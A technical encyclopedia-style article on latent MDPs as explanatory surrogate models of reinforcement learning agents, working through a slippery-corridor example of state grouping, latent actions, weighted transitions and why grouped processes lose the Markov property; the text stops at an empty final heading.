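# Latent Markov decision processes as explanations of reinforcement learning agents

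## Markov decision processes and the explanation of trained agents

A latent Markov decision process, or latent MDP, is a small, explicit model that stands in for the large environment in which a reinforcement learning agent learned. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The environment is often continuous, its dynamics are often unknown, and the trained agent is usually a neural network. A latent MDP replaces the environment with a finite set of states and a table of probabilities, which a person can inspect and verification software can check. Researchers use these models and closely related graphs of abstract states to find out and explain what trained agents do.

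### The Markov decision process

The original environment and the latent model that stands in for it are both Markov decision processes (MDPs). *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) defines an MDP as a tuple of seven parts, ⟨S, A, P, R, ℓ, AP, s_I⟩. A simple example is a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4, with a goal G at the far end. The floor is slightly slippery, so a step sometimes fails.

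| Part | Meaning | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| S | the set of states | cells 1, 2, 3, 4 and the goal G |
| A | the set of actions | "right" and "left" |
| P | the probability of each next state, given the current state and action | a step succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the agent stays put; from G, either action returns it to cell 1 |
| R | the reward for each state and action | 1 for acting in G, 0 everywhere else |
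| AP | the atomic propositions: yes-or-no statements about a state | "the agent is at the goal" |
| ℓ | the labelling function, which gives each state the propositions true in it | the goal proposition for G, nothing for the four cells |
| s_I | the initial state | cell 1 |

("Left" in cell 1 runs into a wall and changes nothing.)

The word "Markov" means that, under P, the next state depends only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, present this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the corridor floor grew more slippery with every lap, the cell number would no longer be enough, and the state would also have to include the number of laps.

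Their chapter also stresses that states and actions can be chosen in many ways. A driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques on the tyres, or decisions about where to go. Each choice gives a different MDP for the same activity. A latent MDP uses this freedom to give a coarser description of a task that already has a fine one, with two functions linking the coarse states and actions to the originals.

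A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting, and it gives each state a probability distribution over actions. The trained agent in the corridor goes right with probability 1 in every state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions such as 1, right, 2, right, 2, right, 3, where the second step failed. Those three steps have probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081.

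To compare policies one needs a score. The usual one is the value of a state, the expected sum of future rewards with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from s and following π.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. In the corridor, the values follow from two equations. Acting in G gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to cell 1, so V(G) = 1 + γV(1). Acting in any other cell gives no reward and moves the agent to the next cell nine times in ten, so V(cell) = γ(0.9 × V(next cell) + 0.1 × V(cell)). With γ = 0.9, each cell's value is about 0.89 times that of the next, and the values rise from 1.44 in cell 1 through 1.62, 1.82 and 2.05 to 2.30 at the goal.

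A related quantity, the action-value Q(s, a), is the expected discounted reward for taking action a once in s and following the policy afterwards. In cell 3, "right" has an action-value of 1.82 and "left" 1.48. Neither action earns an immediate reward, so the difference comes entirely from states that the agent has not reached yet.

Once the policy is fixed, there are no choices left in the model. What remains is a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with set probabilities:

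P_π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

For the corridor agent, this chain is a loop from 1 to G and back, with a 10% chance of a pause in each numbered cell. An average lap takes 4/0.9 + 1, or about 5.4 steps. In the long run, the agent spends 20.4% of its time in each numbered cell and 18.4% at the goal. These shares are the policy's stationary distribution. The chain omits "left" because this agent never goes left, but the MDP still has the probabilities for it. Unlike a bare Markov chain, a model that keeps the untaken actions can support questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

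### Why a neural policy is hard to read

The corridor policy can be stated in one sentence, but real policies cannot, because a table with a row for every state is impossible when states are images or continuous measurements. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) points out that most methods instead approximate the policy or the action-values with a neural network, which a person then needs some further step to understand. The network contains the full policy, since it outputs an action for any state it is given. But its weights do not correspond one by one to cells, goals or plans, so reading them does not explain the behaviour.

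The most common further step is to borrow attribution methods from image classification, where researchers use them to find which parts of the input drove the output. Applied to an agent, these methods produce a saliency map (a heat map over the screen) or a ranking of input features for one decision at a time. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) object that such a result may identify what influenced the action, but doesn't explain how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent will deal with the consequences. In cell 3 of the corridor, a perfect attribution would show that the agent's position mattered, but would not show the goal.

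People tend to fill that gap with their own interpretation. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested a well-known example from Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Trained agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and saliency maps light up around it, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when it moves. They altered the game itself, shifting the bricks sideways and reflecting the scene, and the pattern did not follow. They also reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. Only three of those claims came with further experimental evidence. The maps may well have shown accurately which pixels affected the network's output, but that was not enough to infer the agent's plan.

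In a more recent example that includes future consequences, Gozlan and Goldman (2026, *SPOTting the Future*) trained an agent to run the traffic lights at a simulated four-way junction. Every five seconds the agent reads 21 numbers describing the traffic and picks one of four signal phases. They placed a stalled car upstream of the sensors, so a queue built up where the agent could not detect it. For a decision shortly afterwards, they computed SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its input features by a rule from game theory. The resulting chart ranked the inputs behind the agent's choice, and the choice looked reasonable. Their own method, which samples the agent's likely actions, simulates three steps ahead and compares the branches, recommended that the operator override the agent.

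Gozlan and Goldman examined only one junction and one kind of accident, and they left studies with human operators for later. The comparison is also less even than it looks, because the lookahead ran in a simulator that contained the stalled car, while SHAP had only the sensor readings. Still, no ranking of current inputs could have shown the queue. That requires a model of what happens next, such as a simulator or a table of transition probabilities.

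### One decision or the whole policy

A local explanation covers a single choice, such as why the agent went right in cell 3. A global explanation describes the policy as a whole, such as "The agent runs laps, always to the right."

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2022) tested whether people learn different things from local and global explanations. They showed 133 participants video summaries of three agents playing Pacman. One agent had been trained on the ordinary score, one only on eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. Some participants saw moments sampled from ordinary play, while others saw moments where the choice of action mattered most according to the agent's own action-values. Half of each group also had saliency maps laid over the video. Participants who saw the moments selected by action-values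 were significantly better at identifying the objects that mattered to each agent's strategy. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference, although there was a trend towards better written descriptions when the moments were selected this way. Huber and colleagues concluded that the maps helped people see what an agent attends to and the summaries helped them understand its goals.

Local and global explanations are the ends of a range. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) distinguish requests to explain an action, a trajectory, an entire policy and a behaviour, which is a pattern of actions across many episodes. In their definition, any function that assigns a number to a policy can specify a behaviour. In the corridor, that number could be the average length of a lap. A latent MDP belongs at the global end because it covers every state the agent visits, but one can also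 start it from a single state and follow the probabilities forward.

### Where surrogate models of the MDP fit

A surrogate is a readable substitute for something opaque. Most surrogates in this field replace the policy, for instance with a decision tree that imitates the network. A latent MDP replaces the environment, which is less common. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) sorts more than 250 papers first by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action) and then by how. The policy-level papers include 88 on interpretable policies, 49 on what Saulières calls a "human-readable MDP", 29 on policy summaries and 10 on visual analysis.

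Thirty-three of the 49 start from an MDP with some part that is readable by design, such as a reward function in the form of a tree. The other 16 build a surrogate for an MDP that is not readable, and all of them work only on the state space. Eight group states into clusters, and eight translate raw states into something more meaningful, such as a list of the objects in an image. The 49 do not include the model of Delgrange and colleagues, which supplies new actions, transitions and rewards as well as new states. The survey mostly places graphs that summarise an agent's behaviour as a chain of abstract states among the interpretable policies, though one of the eight clustering methods also draws such a graph.

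The two kinds of surrogate serve different needs. A decision tree that imitates the corridor agent would correctly output "right" for every cell but would not show where moving right leads. A surrogate MDP models the consequences of actions, but it can also be wrong in more ways. Milani and colleagues warn that when a readable policy approximates a neural one, the explanation describes the approximation rather than the original. A latent MDP can involve two approximations, one of the environment and one of the agent acting in it, and the quality of an explanation drawn from the model depends on the accuracy of both.

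### Two other meanings of "latent MDP"

The phrase has at least two other uses in reinforcement learning, and a search will turn up all of them together.

*RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "latent MDP" for a problem with several possible environments. There are M MDPs with the same states and actions but different transitions and rewards. Each episode takes place in one of them, chosen at random, and the agent isn't told which. Suppose there are two equally likely corridors, one where a step succeeds 90% of the time and one where it succeeds only half the time. The agent always knows which cell it is in, but not which corridor. If its first step succeeds, the probability that it is in the better corridor rises from 50% to 64%. If the step fails, the probability falls to 17%. Not knowing the MDP makes the problem harder, and Kwon and colleagues prove that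 in general the number of episodes needed to learn a nearly optimal policy grows exponentially with M. Earlier papers called the same setting a hidden-model MDP, a contextual MDP or a multi-modal MDP, among other names.

The second use is closer to a surrogate model and easier to confuse with one. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the block MDP under that name. In a block MDP, the environment has a small number of hidden states, each of which generates rich observations such as camera images, and every observation can come from only one hidden state. A corridor seen through a camera would qualify if each cell produced thousands of different pictures but no picture could come from two cells. A learner can then try to recover the decoder from pictures to cells and plan with the cells alone. *PAC Guarantees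 for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "latent MDP" for the small hidden model in this setting. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (Amortila, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses "base MDP" instead, to distinguish it from the MDP over observations.

A decoder and a state embedding, the function that sends original states to latent ones, both map a large state space to a small one, but they rest on different assumptions about the world. A block MDP has a true small model behind the observations that the learner tries to find. Delgrange and colleagues don't assume that such a model exists, so they construct the latent states. A pendulum's continuous angle, for example, has no correct division into 20 or 200 pieces, and any division loses some information. The error of the latent MDP therefore has to be measured, whereas in a block MDP a perfect decoder would reduce the error to zero.

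## Latent states, latent actions and the functions that link them to the original

A latent MDP, M̄ = ⟨S̄, Ā, P̄, R̄, ℓ̄, AP, s̄_I⟩, has the same seven kinds of component as the original. Only the atomic propositions AP carry over unchanged, so "the agent is at the goal" can describe a state in either model. Delgrange and colleagues link the two models with a state embedding φ, which maps each original state to a latent state, and an action embedding ψ, which turns a latent action into an action that can be taken in the original environment. The latent MDP and these two functions form the latent space model, ⟨M̄, φ, ψ⟩.

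A small latent space model of the corridor could have three latent states, called A, B and G. (This A is a latent state and has nothing to do with the action set A.)

| Part | In the corridor |
|---|---|
| S̄ | A, B, G |
| φ | φ(1) = φ(2) = A; φ(3) = φ(4) = B; φ(G) = G |
| Ā | "right" and "left" |
| ψ | returns each action unchanged |
| ℓ̄ | the goal proposition for G, nothing for A and B |
| s̄_I | A, because the agent starts in cell 1 |

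The transitions P̄ and rewards R̄ have to combine cells that behave differently, and the next section works them out.

### A latent state as a set of original states

The latent state A corresponds to the set of original states {1, 2}. Every original state belongs to exactly one latent state, so φ divides the original states into regions that do not overlap. In a continuous environment, one region can contain infinitely many states. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the simple example of a function that rounds every non-negative number up to the next whole number. When φ is a neural network, the regions can have any shape, and a person may not be able to describe them in words.

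What φ discards is the position inside the region. Once the agent is in A, the latent MDP has no record of whether it needs one successful step or two to reach B. More latent states mean smaller regions and a smaller loss, but also a larger model. In their 2021 paper, Delgrange and colleagues tried sizes from 512 latent states with two actions to 65,536 with five, a range that verification software can handle. Their follow-up, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, lists these sizes for five standard control tasks:

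| Task | Original state | Original actions | Latent states | Latent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 4 numbers | 2 | 512 | 2 |
| MountainCar (drive out of a valley) | 2 numbers | 2 | 1,024 | 2 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | 6 numbers | 3 | 8,192 | 3 |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 8 numbers | two numbers from −1 to 1 | 16,384 | 3 |
| Pendulum (swing up a pendulum) | 3 numbers | one number from −2 to 2 | 8,192 | 3 |

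Even 512 states, though few for a computer, are too many for a person to read one by one, so a finite model is only a starting point for an explanation. Someone still has to query it or group its states further.

### Reasons for merging states

In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) identified five types of reasons that had been proposed for merging states. Abel writes each type as a condition that if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then the states s₁ and s₂ must agree in a particular respect.

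The strictest condition is that the two states share a model, meaning that each action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each latent state. Bisimulation, covered in its own section below, is based on this idea. A looser condition requires only the same optimal action-values Q*, the action-values under the best possible policy. Still looser conditions require only the same best action and value, or just the same best action.

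Each cell of the corridor is a different distance from the goal, so no two cells share a model or an optimal value. The grouping into A and B therefore meets only the loosest condition, that merged cells share a best action, which here is "right". That condition would also allow all four cells to merge into one. The single merged state would predict the agent's actions perfectly but would not show its progress, so a shared best action is rarely enough for an explanation.

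Abel's example is a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. The agent's sideways position doesn't affect its distance from the exit, so all the cells in a row can merge into one state. This reduces a hallway N cells wide and M cells long from N × M states to M without changing the optimal values.

Such clean cases are uncommon. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact conditions find nothing to merge in environments where no two situations are exactly alike. The usual remedy is a tolerance. If φ merges only states whose optimal action-values differ by at most ε, then, by a bound in Abel's thesis, the best policy on the merged states falls short of the optimum by at most

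2ε R_max / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest reward. In the corridor, the action-values of "right" in cells 3 and 4 differ by about 0.225, so the grouping needs an ε of that size. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the bound comes to 45. No state in the corridor is worth more than 2.30, so the bound is useless here, and the true loss is zero because going right is best everywhere.

A tolerance also doesn't determine a unique grouping. With ε = 0.21, cell 2 could merge with cell 1 or cell 3, but cells 1 and 3 are too far apart to merge with each other. Rounding all action-values up to multiples of a fixed step gives a unique grouping, though a somewhat arbitrary one. For example, a step of 0.5 merges only cells 2 and 3.

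Delgrange and colleagues fix the number of latent states and train φ to make the latent MDP behave as much like the original as possible, without picking a tolerance in advance. This objective is a graded version of the shared-model condition.

### Latent actions

The LunarLander agent sets two engine controls, each to any value between −1 and 1. A table of transition probabilities needs a row for every pair of state and action, so a continuous range of actions would require infinitely many rows, even with few states. The latent space model replaces this range with three latent actions, so its table has 16,384 × 3 = 49,152 rows, three for each latent state. The function ψ then converts the chosen latent action into engine settings.

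These settings depend on both the state and the latent action. Latent action 2 could mean a hard burn in one latent state and a gentle one in another, so counting how often the agent picks it would reveal little about how the agent uses its engines.

When the original actions are already discrete, Delgrange and colleagues set Ā = A and let ψ return its input, as in the corridor. They make an exception when the action set is too large to handle or the user wants a coarser one.

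The two papers define ψ differently:

- 2021: ψ : S × Ā → A, from the original state and the latent action
- 2023: ψ : S̄ × Ā → A, from the latent state and the latent action

Suppose one latent state of the pendulum covers all angles between 4 and 6 degrees from upright. Under the 2021 definition, a latent action can decode to a torque that increases with the exact angle. Under the 2023 definition, it decodes to one torque for the whole region. This rules out fine adjustments inside a latent state and limits the pendulum to 8,192 × 3 = 24,576 different torques. But it also makes the decoder a finite table, so the latent state and latent action are enough to look up the agent's torque.

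The two definitions are close in practice. The ψ that Delgrange and colleagues trained in 2021 already received the original state only through φ. During training φ is probabilistic, and ψ averages over the latent states to which φ might map the original state. Once φ is deterministic, it maps each original state to a single latent state, so ψ no longer needs to average and fits the 2023 definition.

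### Running a latent policy in the original environment

A latent policy π̄ chooses latent actions from latent states, so it needs φ and ψ to act in the original environment. Delgrange and colleagues describe the loop as follows, here with the 2023 form of ψ:

1. The environment is in state s, and φ gives the latent state s̄ = φ(s).
2. The latent policy draws a latent action ā from π̄(· | s̄).
3. ψ decodes it into an original action, a = ψ(s̄, ā).
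4. The environment gives the reward R(s, a) and draws the next state s′ from P(· | s, a).
5. φ embeds s′, and the loop starts again.

Suppose the corridor agent is in cell 2 and its latent policy always chooses "right". φ maps cell 2 to A, the policy chooses "right" in A, and ψ leaves the action unchanged. With probability 0.9 the agent reaches cell 3, which φ maps to B. With probability 0.1 it stays in cell 2, and so in A. If the agent were in cell 1, the latent state and action would be the same, but it could not reach B in one step.

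This loop doesn't use the latent transitions P̄, because the original environment determines what happens next. The same policy can also run entirely inside the latent MDP, drawing each next latent state from P̄ without using φ or ψ. An explanation based on the latent MDP describes the run inside it, which may differ from the run in the original environment.

The loop also forces the policy to treat cells 1 and 2 alike, so no latent policy exactly matches an agent that goes right from cell 1 and left from cell 2. Abel measures the effect of this restriction by the value loss, which is the difference in value between the optimal policy and the best policy that φ allows. A small value loss means that a good latent policy exists, but Abel adds that a learning algorithm may still fail to find it.

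One can also follow the original agent, rather than a latent policy, through the latent states. Delgrange and colleagues do this with an action encoder, which maps each of the agent's actions to a latent action, in the opposite direction to ψ. But the agent still chooses its actions based on original states, so the run depends on the original environment at every step, and the usual verification methods do not apply. They therefore train a latent policy to imitate the agent, and their guarantees are about that policy.

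### MDP homomorphisms

A longer corridor has the goal in the middle and four cells on each side, numbered 1 to 4 on the left and 1′ to 4′ on the right. After reaching the goal, the agent restarts at either end with equal probability. Cells 3 and 3′ are mirror images, but "right" leads towards the goal from cell 3 and away from it in cell 3′. Under a condition that compares two states action by action, the two cells can't be merged, so the model needs all nine states. If the actions are "towards" and "away" instead, each mirror-image pair can be merged, which gives the original five-state corridor.

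An MDP homomorphism is a map that merges states and relabels actions in this way. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, built a general framework of abstraction on such maps. Van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues (2020), in *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms*, give the definition. It consists of a state map φ and, for each state s, an action map α_s from original actions to latent ones, such that for all states and actions

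P̄(φ(s′) | φ(s), α_s(a)) = Σ P(s″ | s, a), summed over all s″ with φ(s″) = φ(s′),

R̄(φ(s), α_s(a)) = R(s, a).

In the folded corridor, α₃(right) and α₃′(left) are both "towards". To act in the original, one picks any original action that α_s maps to the chosen latent action. Van der Pol and colleagues call this lifting the policy. An optimal policy in the small model always lifts to an optimal policy in the original.

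A homomorphism requires both equations to hold exactly, whereas a latent space model allows errors and measures them. They also differ in how they treat actions. The 2021 definition of ψ can express the fold because ψ receives the original state, with ψ(3, towards) = right and ψ(3′, towards) = left. The 2023 definition can't, because if φ merges cells 3 and 3′, the decoder gets the same input in both and sends the agent the wrong way in one of them. This is probably a more serious loss than that of the pendulum's fine adjustments, because a model of the longer corridor would have to keep nine states when five would be enough.

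Van der Pol and colleagues trained neural networks to satisfy the two equations approximately. When rewards are rare, the networks can do this trivially by mapping every state to the same point, so part of the training loss pushes different states apart. For deterministic MDPs, they proved that the result is a true homomorphism if the training data cover every state and action and the loss falls to zero. They note that the loss will not quite reach zero, because the method chooses the states to push apart at random and sometimes chooses the correct next state.

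### "Latent actions" inferred from video

In robot learning, "latent action" has another meaning. Researchers train models on videos without recorded actions. One network takes two consecutive frames and outputs a short code, called the latent action, and another is trained to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. Researchers hope that the code will match the unknown real action well enough to serve as a training label. In a latent space model, by contrast, the original actions are known, and ψ decodes latent actions into them.

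Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, show how that hope can fail. If the background changes between the frames, the second network can get information about the change only through the code. They proved for linear models that, when the background varies enough, every optimal code carries information about the background of the next frame. They also tested an existing model on robot videos, replacing the later frame with one of a different robot body making the same movement. The reconstructed frame resembled the replacement. Its quality was 7.3 decibels lower than in normal reconstruction when measured against the true next frame, but only 1.9 decibels lower when measured against the replacement.

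### Probabilistic assignment to latent states and actions

φ does not have to send each state to a single latent state. In soft state aggregation, an early idea that Abel reviews, each state has a probability distribution over abstract states, and the agent draws one whenever it acts. Cell 2 might go to A 70% of the time and to B 30%.

Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, does the same for actions. A soft state-action abstraction has four probabilistic parts. A state encoder and an action encoder map the original states and actions to abstract ones, and a state decoder and an action decoder map them back. The action encoder also takes the original state as an input, so it can map "right" in cell 3 and "left" in cell 3′ to the same abstract action. Rosas gives the example of walking, where "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left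 is planted and the left leg when the right is planted. An MDP homomorphism is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

To choose the probabilities, Rosas turns to rate-distortion theory, which studies how far one can compress data for a given amount of error. The method minimises

I(S̄; S) + λ I(Ā; S, A | S̄) + β × distortion.

The first term is the information, in bits, that the abstract state keeps about the original state. The second is the additional information that the abstract action keeps, weighted by λ. The distortion is the average difference, in rewards and consequences, between an original state-action pair and the pair that replaces it after decoding. A larger β gives a finer abstraction. Rosas starts with a small β and increases it once the remaining learning error is about as small as the error from the abstraction.

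Rosas tested the method on three small grid tasks: moving between four rooms, driving a taxi passenger to a destination, and fetching a key to open a door. The table gives the size of each abstraction as a fraction of all state-action pairs. The soft abstraction is the first whose policy was optimal.

| Task | State-action pairs | Exact merging of states | Exact homomorphism | Soft abstraction | Share of states × share of actions |
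|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 1.0 | 0.952 | 0.318 | 0.368 × 0.864 |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.159 | 0.665 × 0.239 |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 1.0 | 0.201 | 0.133 | 0.373 × 0.357 |

Merging states exactly did not reduce the size of any of the three tasks, which supports the warning of Abel and colleagues. Matching actions as well reduced the size of Taxi by two thirds, where picking up and dropping off matter only in special situations. Rosas's soft abstractions were smaller still, but they had to preserve only an optimal policy, while the exact methods preserve all the values. The soft sizes are also calculated from bits of information, so 0.318 of 1,664 does not correspond to a list of 529 pairs that someone could read.

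Rosas checked whether the abstract states meant anything to a person. In another task, the agent looks after a ring of two to seven computers and can reboot one at a time. Of the features Rosas tried, the abstract states carried the most information about patterns of failure among neighbouring machines, followed by the total number of failed machines, both of which an operator would recognise.

Still, probabilistic assignment makes an explanation harder to state, because "the agent is in latent state A" is then true only with some probability. Where interpretation matters, Rosas suggests making the assignments definite by letting β grow without limit, and controlling the model's size through the number of abstract states and actions instead.

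## Latent transitions and rewards

The latent MDP's behaviour depends on how the corridor's cells are grouped into A, B and G, and on how much each cell counts towards its group. In A, "right" never leads from cell 1 straight to B, but it leads from cell 2 to B with probability 0.9. The latent MDP has only one probability of moving from A to B under "right", and its value depends on how cells 1 and 2 are weighted.

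### Weighting the original states

Abel builds an abstract MDP, which is a latent MDP that keeps the original actions, from three things: the original MDP, the grouping φ and a weighting function w. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 within each group, and Abel and colleagues place no other restriction on them. Each latent transition probability is a weighted average of original ones:

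P̄(s̄′ | s̄, a) = Σ w(s) Σ P(s′ | s, a).

The first sum runs over the original states s in the group s̄, and the second over the original states s′ in the group s̄′. The second sum is therefore the chance that action a takes the agent from s to anywhere in s̄′. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, average the rewards in the same way:

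R̄(s̄, a) = Σ w(s) R(s, a).

If the model has latent actions, ψ(s̄, ā) replaces a on the right-hand side. In a continuous environment, the sums over states become integrals.

With equal weights in the corridor, P̄(B | A, right) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The other entries follow in the same way:

| Latent state | Action | To A | To B | To G | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
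| A | left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | right | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| B | left | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| G | either | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Other weights give different tables. Putting all of A's weight on cell 2 raises P̄(B | A, right) to 0.9, while putting it all on cell 1 lowers this probability to 0, so the agent never leaves A. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) points out that one grouping allows a range of abstract MDPs.

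Averaging can also produce a reward that none of the merged states gives. Suppose that acting in cell 4 gives a reward of 0.2 and acting in cell 3 still gives nothing. Then R̄(B, right) = 0.1. The agent receives nothing in B until it reaches cell 4, but someone reading the table would think it receives a small reward on every step. *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022) avoids this problem by grouping states only if they give the same reward for each action. The weights then have no effect on R̄, though they still affect P̄.

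### Weights from the agent's own visits

The obvious weights for explaining an agent are the ones that reflect where it spends its time. If d_π(s) is the share of time that policy π spends in state s, the weight is

w_π(s) = d_π(s) / Σ d_π(s′), summed over all s′ in the same group as s.

The corridor agent spends equal time in each numbered cell, so these weights are all 0.5 and the table above is already correct for it.

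It would be wrong for a different agent. An agent that flips a fair coin between "right" and "left" at every step, for example, keeps drifting back towards the start and visits cells 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2 : 1. Cell 4 then has only a third of B's weight, so P̄(G | B, right) falls from 0.45 to 0.3. The number changes because this agent is more often in cell 3 when it is in B. The floor is no more slippery, and "right" still means the same thing.

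This matters for questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Turning left in B leads to A with probability 0.45 under the first agent's weights and 0.6 under the second's. A latent MDP weighted by visits describes the environment as one agent uses it, so a reader who assumes it describes the corridor independently of the agent will get some answers wrong.

### A correct average and an impossible shortcut

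For the agent that always goes right, the latent model exactly matches the average number of steps to the goal. From cell 1, the agent takes 4/0.9 = 4.44 steps on average. In the latent MDP, it needs two successful moves, from A to B and from B to G, which take 2/0.45 = 4.44 steps on average.

In *Abstract Reward Processes*, Chaudhari, da Silva and colleagues (2024) consider tasks that end after a limited time, with no discounting, and weight each group by the policy's own visits. They prove that the expected total reward in the grouped model then equals the policy's true expected total reward, whatever the grouping. If each step before the goal counts as a reward of 1, the total reward is the length of the journey, so the grouped model must preserve the average length.

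The theorem holds for every grouping, so a correct average doesn't show that a grouping is good. Merging all four cells into a single state gives a 0.225 chance of reaching the goal at each step, so the average is again 1/0.225 = 4.44 steps. But this model also allows the agent to jump from cell 1 to the goal in one step.

The three-state model has a milder version of the same fault. It gives a probability of 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 of going from A to G in two steps. This is impossible from any cell in A, since reaching G takes at least three steps from cell 2 and four from cell 1. The next table compares the chance of having reached the goal after a given number of steps.

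| Steps | Original, from cell 1 | Latent MDP, from A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 8 | over 0.999 | 0.94 |

The latent journeys have the right mean length, but their standard deviation is 2.3 steps instead of 0.7. When the latent MDP is drawn as a graph, the agent appears to take the quick route from A to B to G one time in five. Each arrow on that route is correct as an average over the agent's visits, and the error comes only from chaining the two arrows together.

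With discounting, the spread also affects values. For γ = 0.9, the latent MDP gives A a value of 1.53, while the agent's true starting point, cell 1, has a value of 1.44. Part of the gap is because A also represents cell 2, which is closer to the goal. But the goal's latent state represents no other cell, and its value is also too high, at 2.37 instead of 2.30, because rewards from the impossible early arrivals are discounted less.

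### Why the grouped process is not Markov

An agent that has just entered B from A must be in cell 3, so its chance of reaching G on the next step is 0. If it takes that step and is still in B, it is in cell 4 with probability 0.9, and its chance of reaching G on the following step is 0.81. The latent MDP gives 0.45 both times. The chance of reaching G depends on how long the agent has been in B, which the latent state doesn't record, so the sequence of latent states is not Markov, even though the sequence of cells is.

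Rewards can lose the Markov property in the same way. Vereecken and colleagues give a five-state example in which two states are merged. The same action in the merged state earns 0 or 1 depending on the previous action, so no single entry in a reward table can be right for both histories.

Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, treat grouping as a special case of a partially observable MDP (POMDP), where the agent's observation may not reveal the state. Here the observation is the latent state φ(s), and the agent is uncertain only because several original states share the same latent state. Accurate prediction then requires a belief, which is a probability for each original state given everything observed so far. The 0 and 0.81 above come from such a belief, which initially puts all its probability on cell 3 and then shifts towards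 cell 4. A latent MDP replaces this changing belief with the fixed weights w.

Predicting a latent transition can require a long history. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh et al., 2021) describes an MDP with four states, two of which are merged. If the two merged states are weighted according to random behaviour, one action leads from the merged state to a particular latent state with probability 0.5, but the true probability can be 1 given the previous latent state and action. If the agent first repeats the other action N times inside the merged state, an observer has to remember N + 1 steps to know which of the two states the agent is in.

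### When grouping keeps the Markov property

Allen and colleagues prove that a grouping keeps the Markov property if two conditions hold at every time step and for every policy that treats merged states alike.

1. **Inverse model.** Given the states before and after a step, the probability that the agent took action a is the same whether one looks at the original states or the latent ones.
2. **Density ratio.** For every original state s′ in the group s̄′, P(s̄′ | s̄) / P(s̄′) = P(s′ | s̄) / P(s′).

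The second condition can be rearranged as P(s′ | s̄) / P(s̄′ | s̄) = P(s′) / P(s̄′). The left side is the probability that the agent is in s′, given that it is in the group s̄′ and came from s̄. The right side is the same probability without the knowledge of where it came from. The condition therefore requires that the previous latent state give no information about where the agent is inside its present group. The corridor doesn't meet this condition, because an agent in B is in cell 3 half the time, but an agent that has just entered B from A is always in cell 3.

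The first condition is like the second, but applies to actions instead of previous states. The agent that always goes right meets it trivially, because there is only one action to guess. The coin-flipping agent doesn't meet it, because a move from cell 2 to cell 1 can only result from "left", but in the latent MDP the same move looks like staying in A, which either action can cause.

The inverse model alone is not enough to make the latent transitions Markov. In the four-state example, the action can be inferred from every transition in both the original and grouped MDPs, but the next latent state still depends on the history.

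Allen and colleagues turned the two conditions into training tasks for a neural φ. One network predicts the action taken between two consecutive latent states, and another is trained to distinguish real consecutive pairs from shuffled ones. They tested the method on a 6 × 6 grid that the agent observes only through noisy images. An agent using the learned φ performed as well as one given its true coordinates, though training on the first task alone worked about equally well there. The grid is a favourable case because many images show the same position, and merging them loses nothing.

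### Finer groups and longer memory

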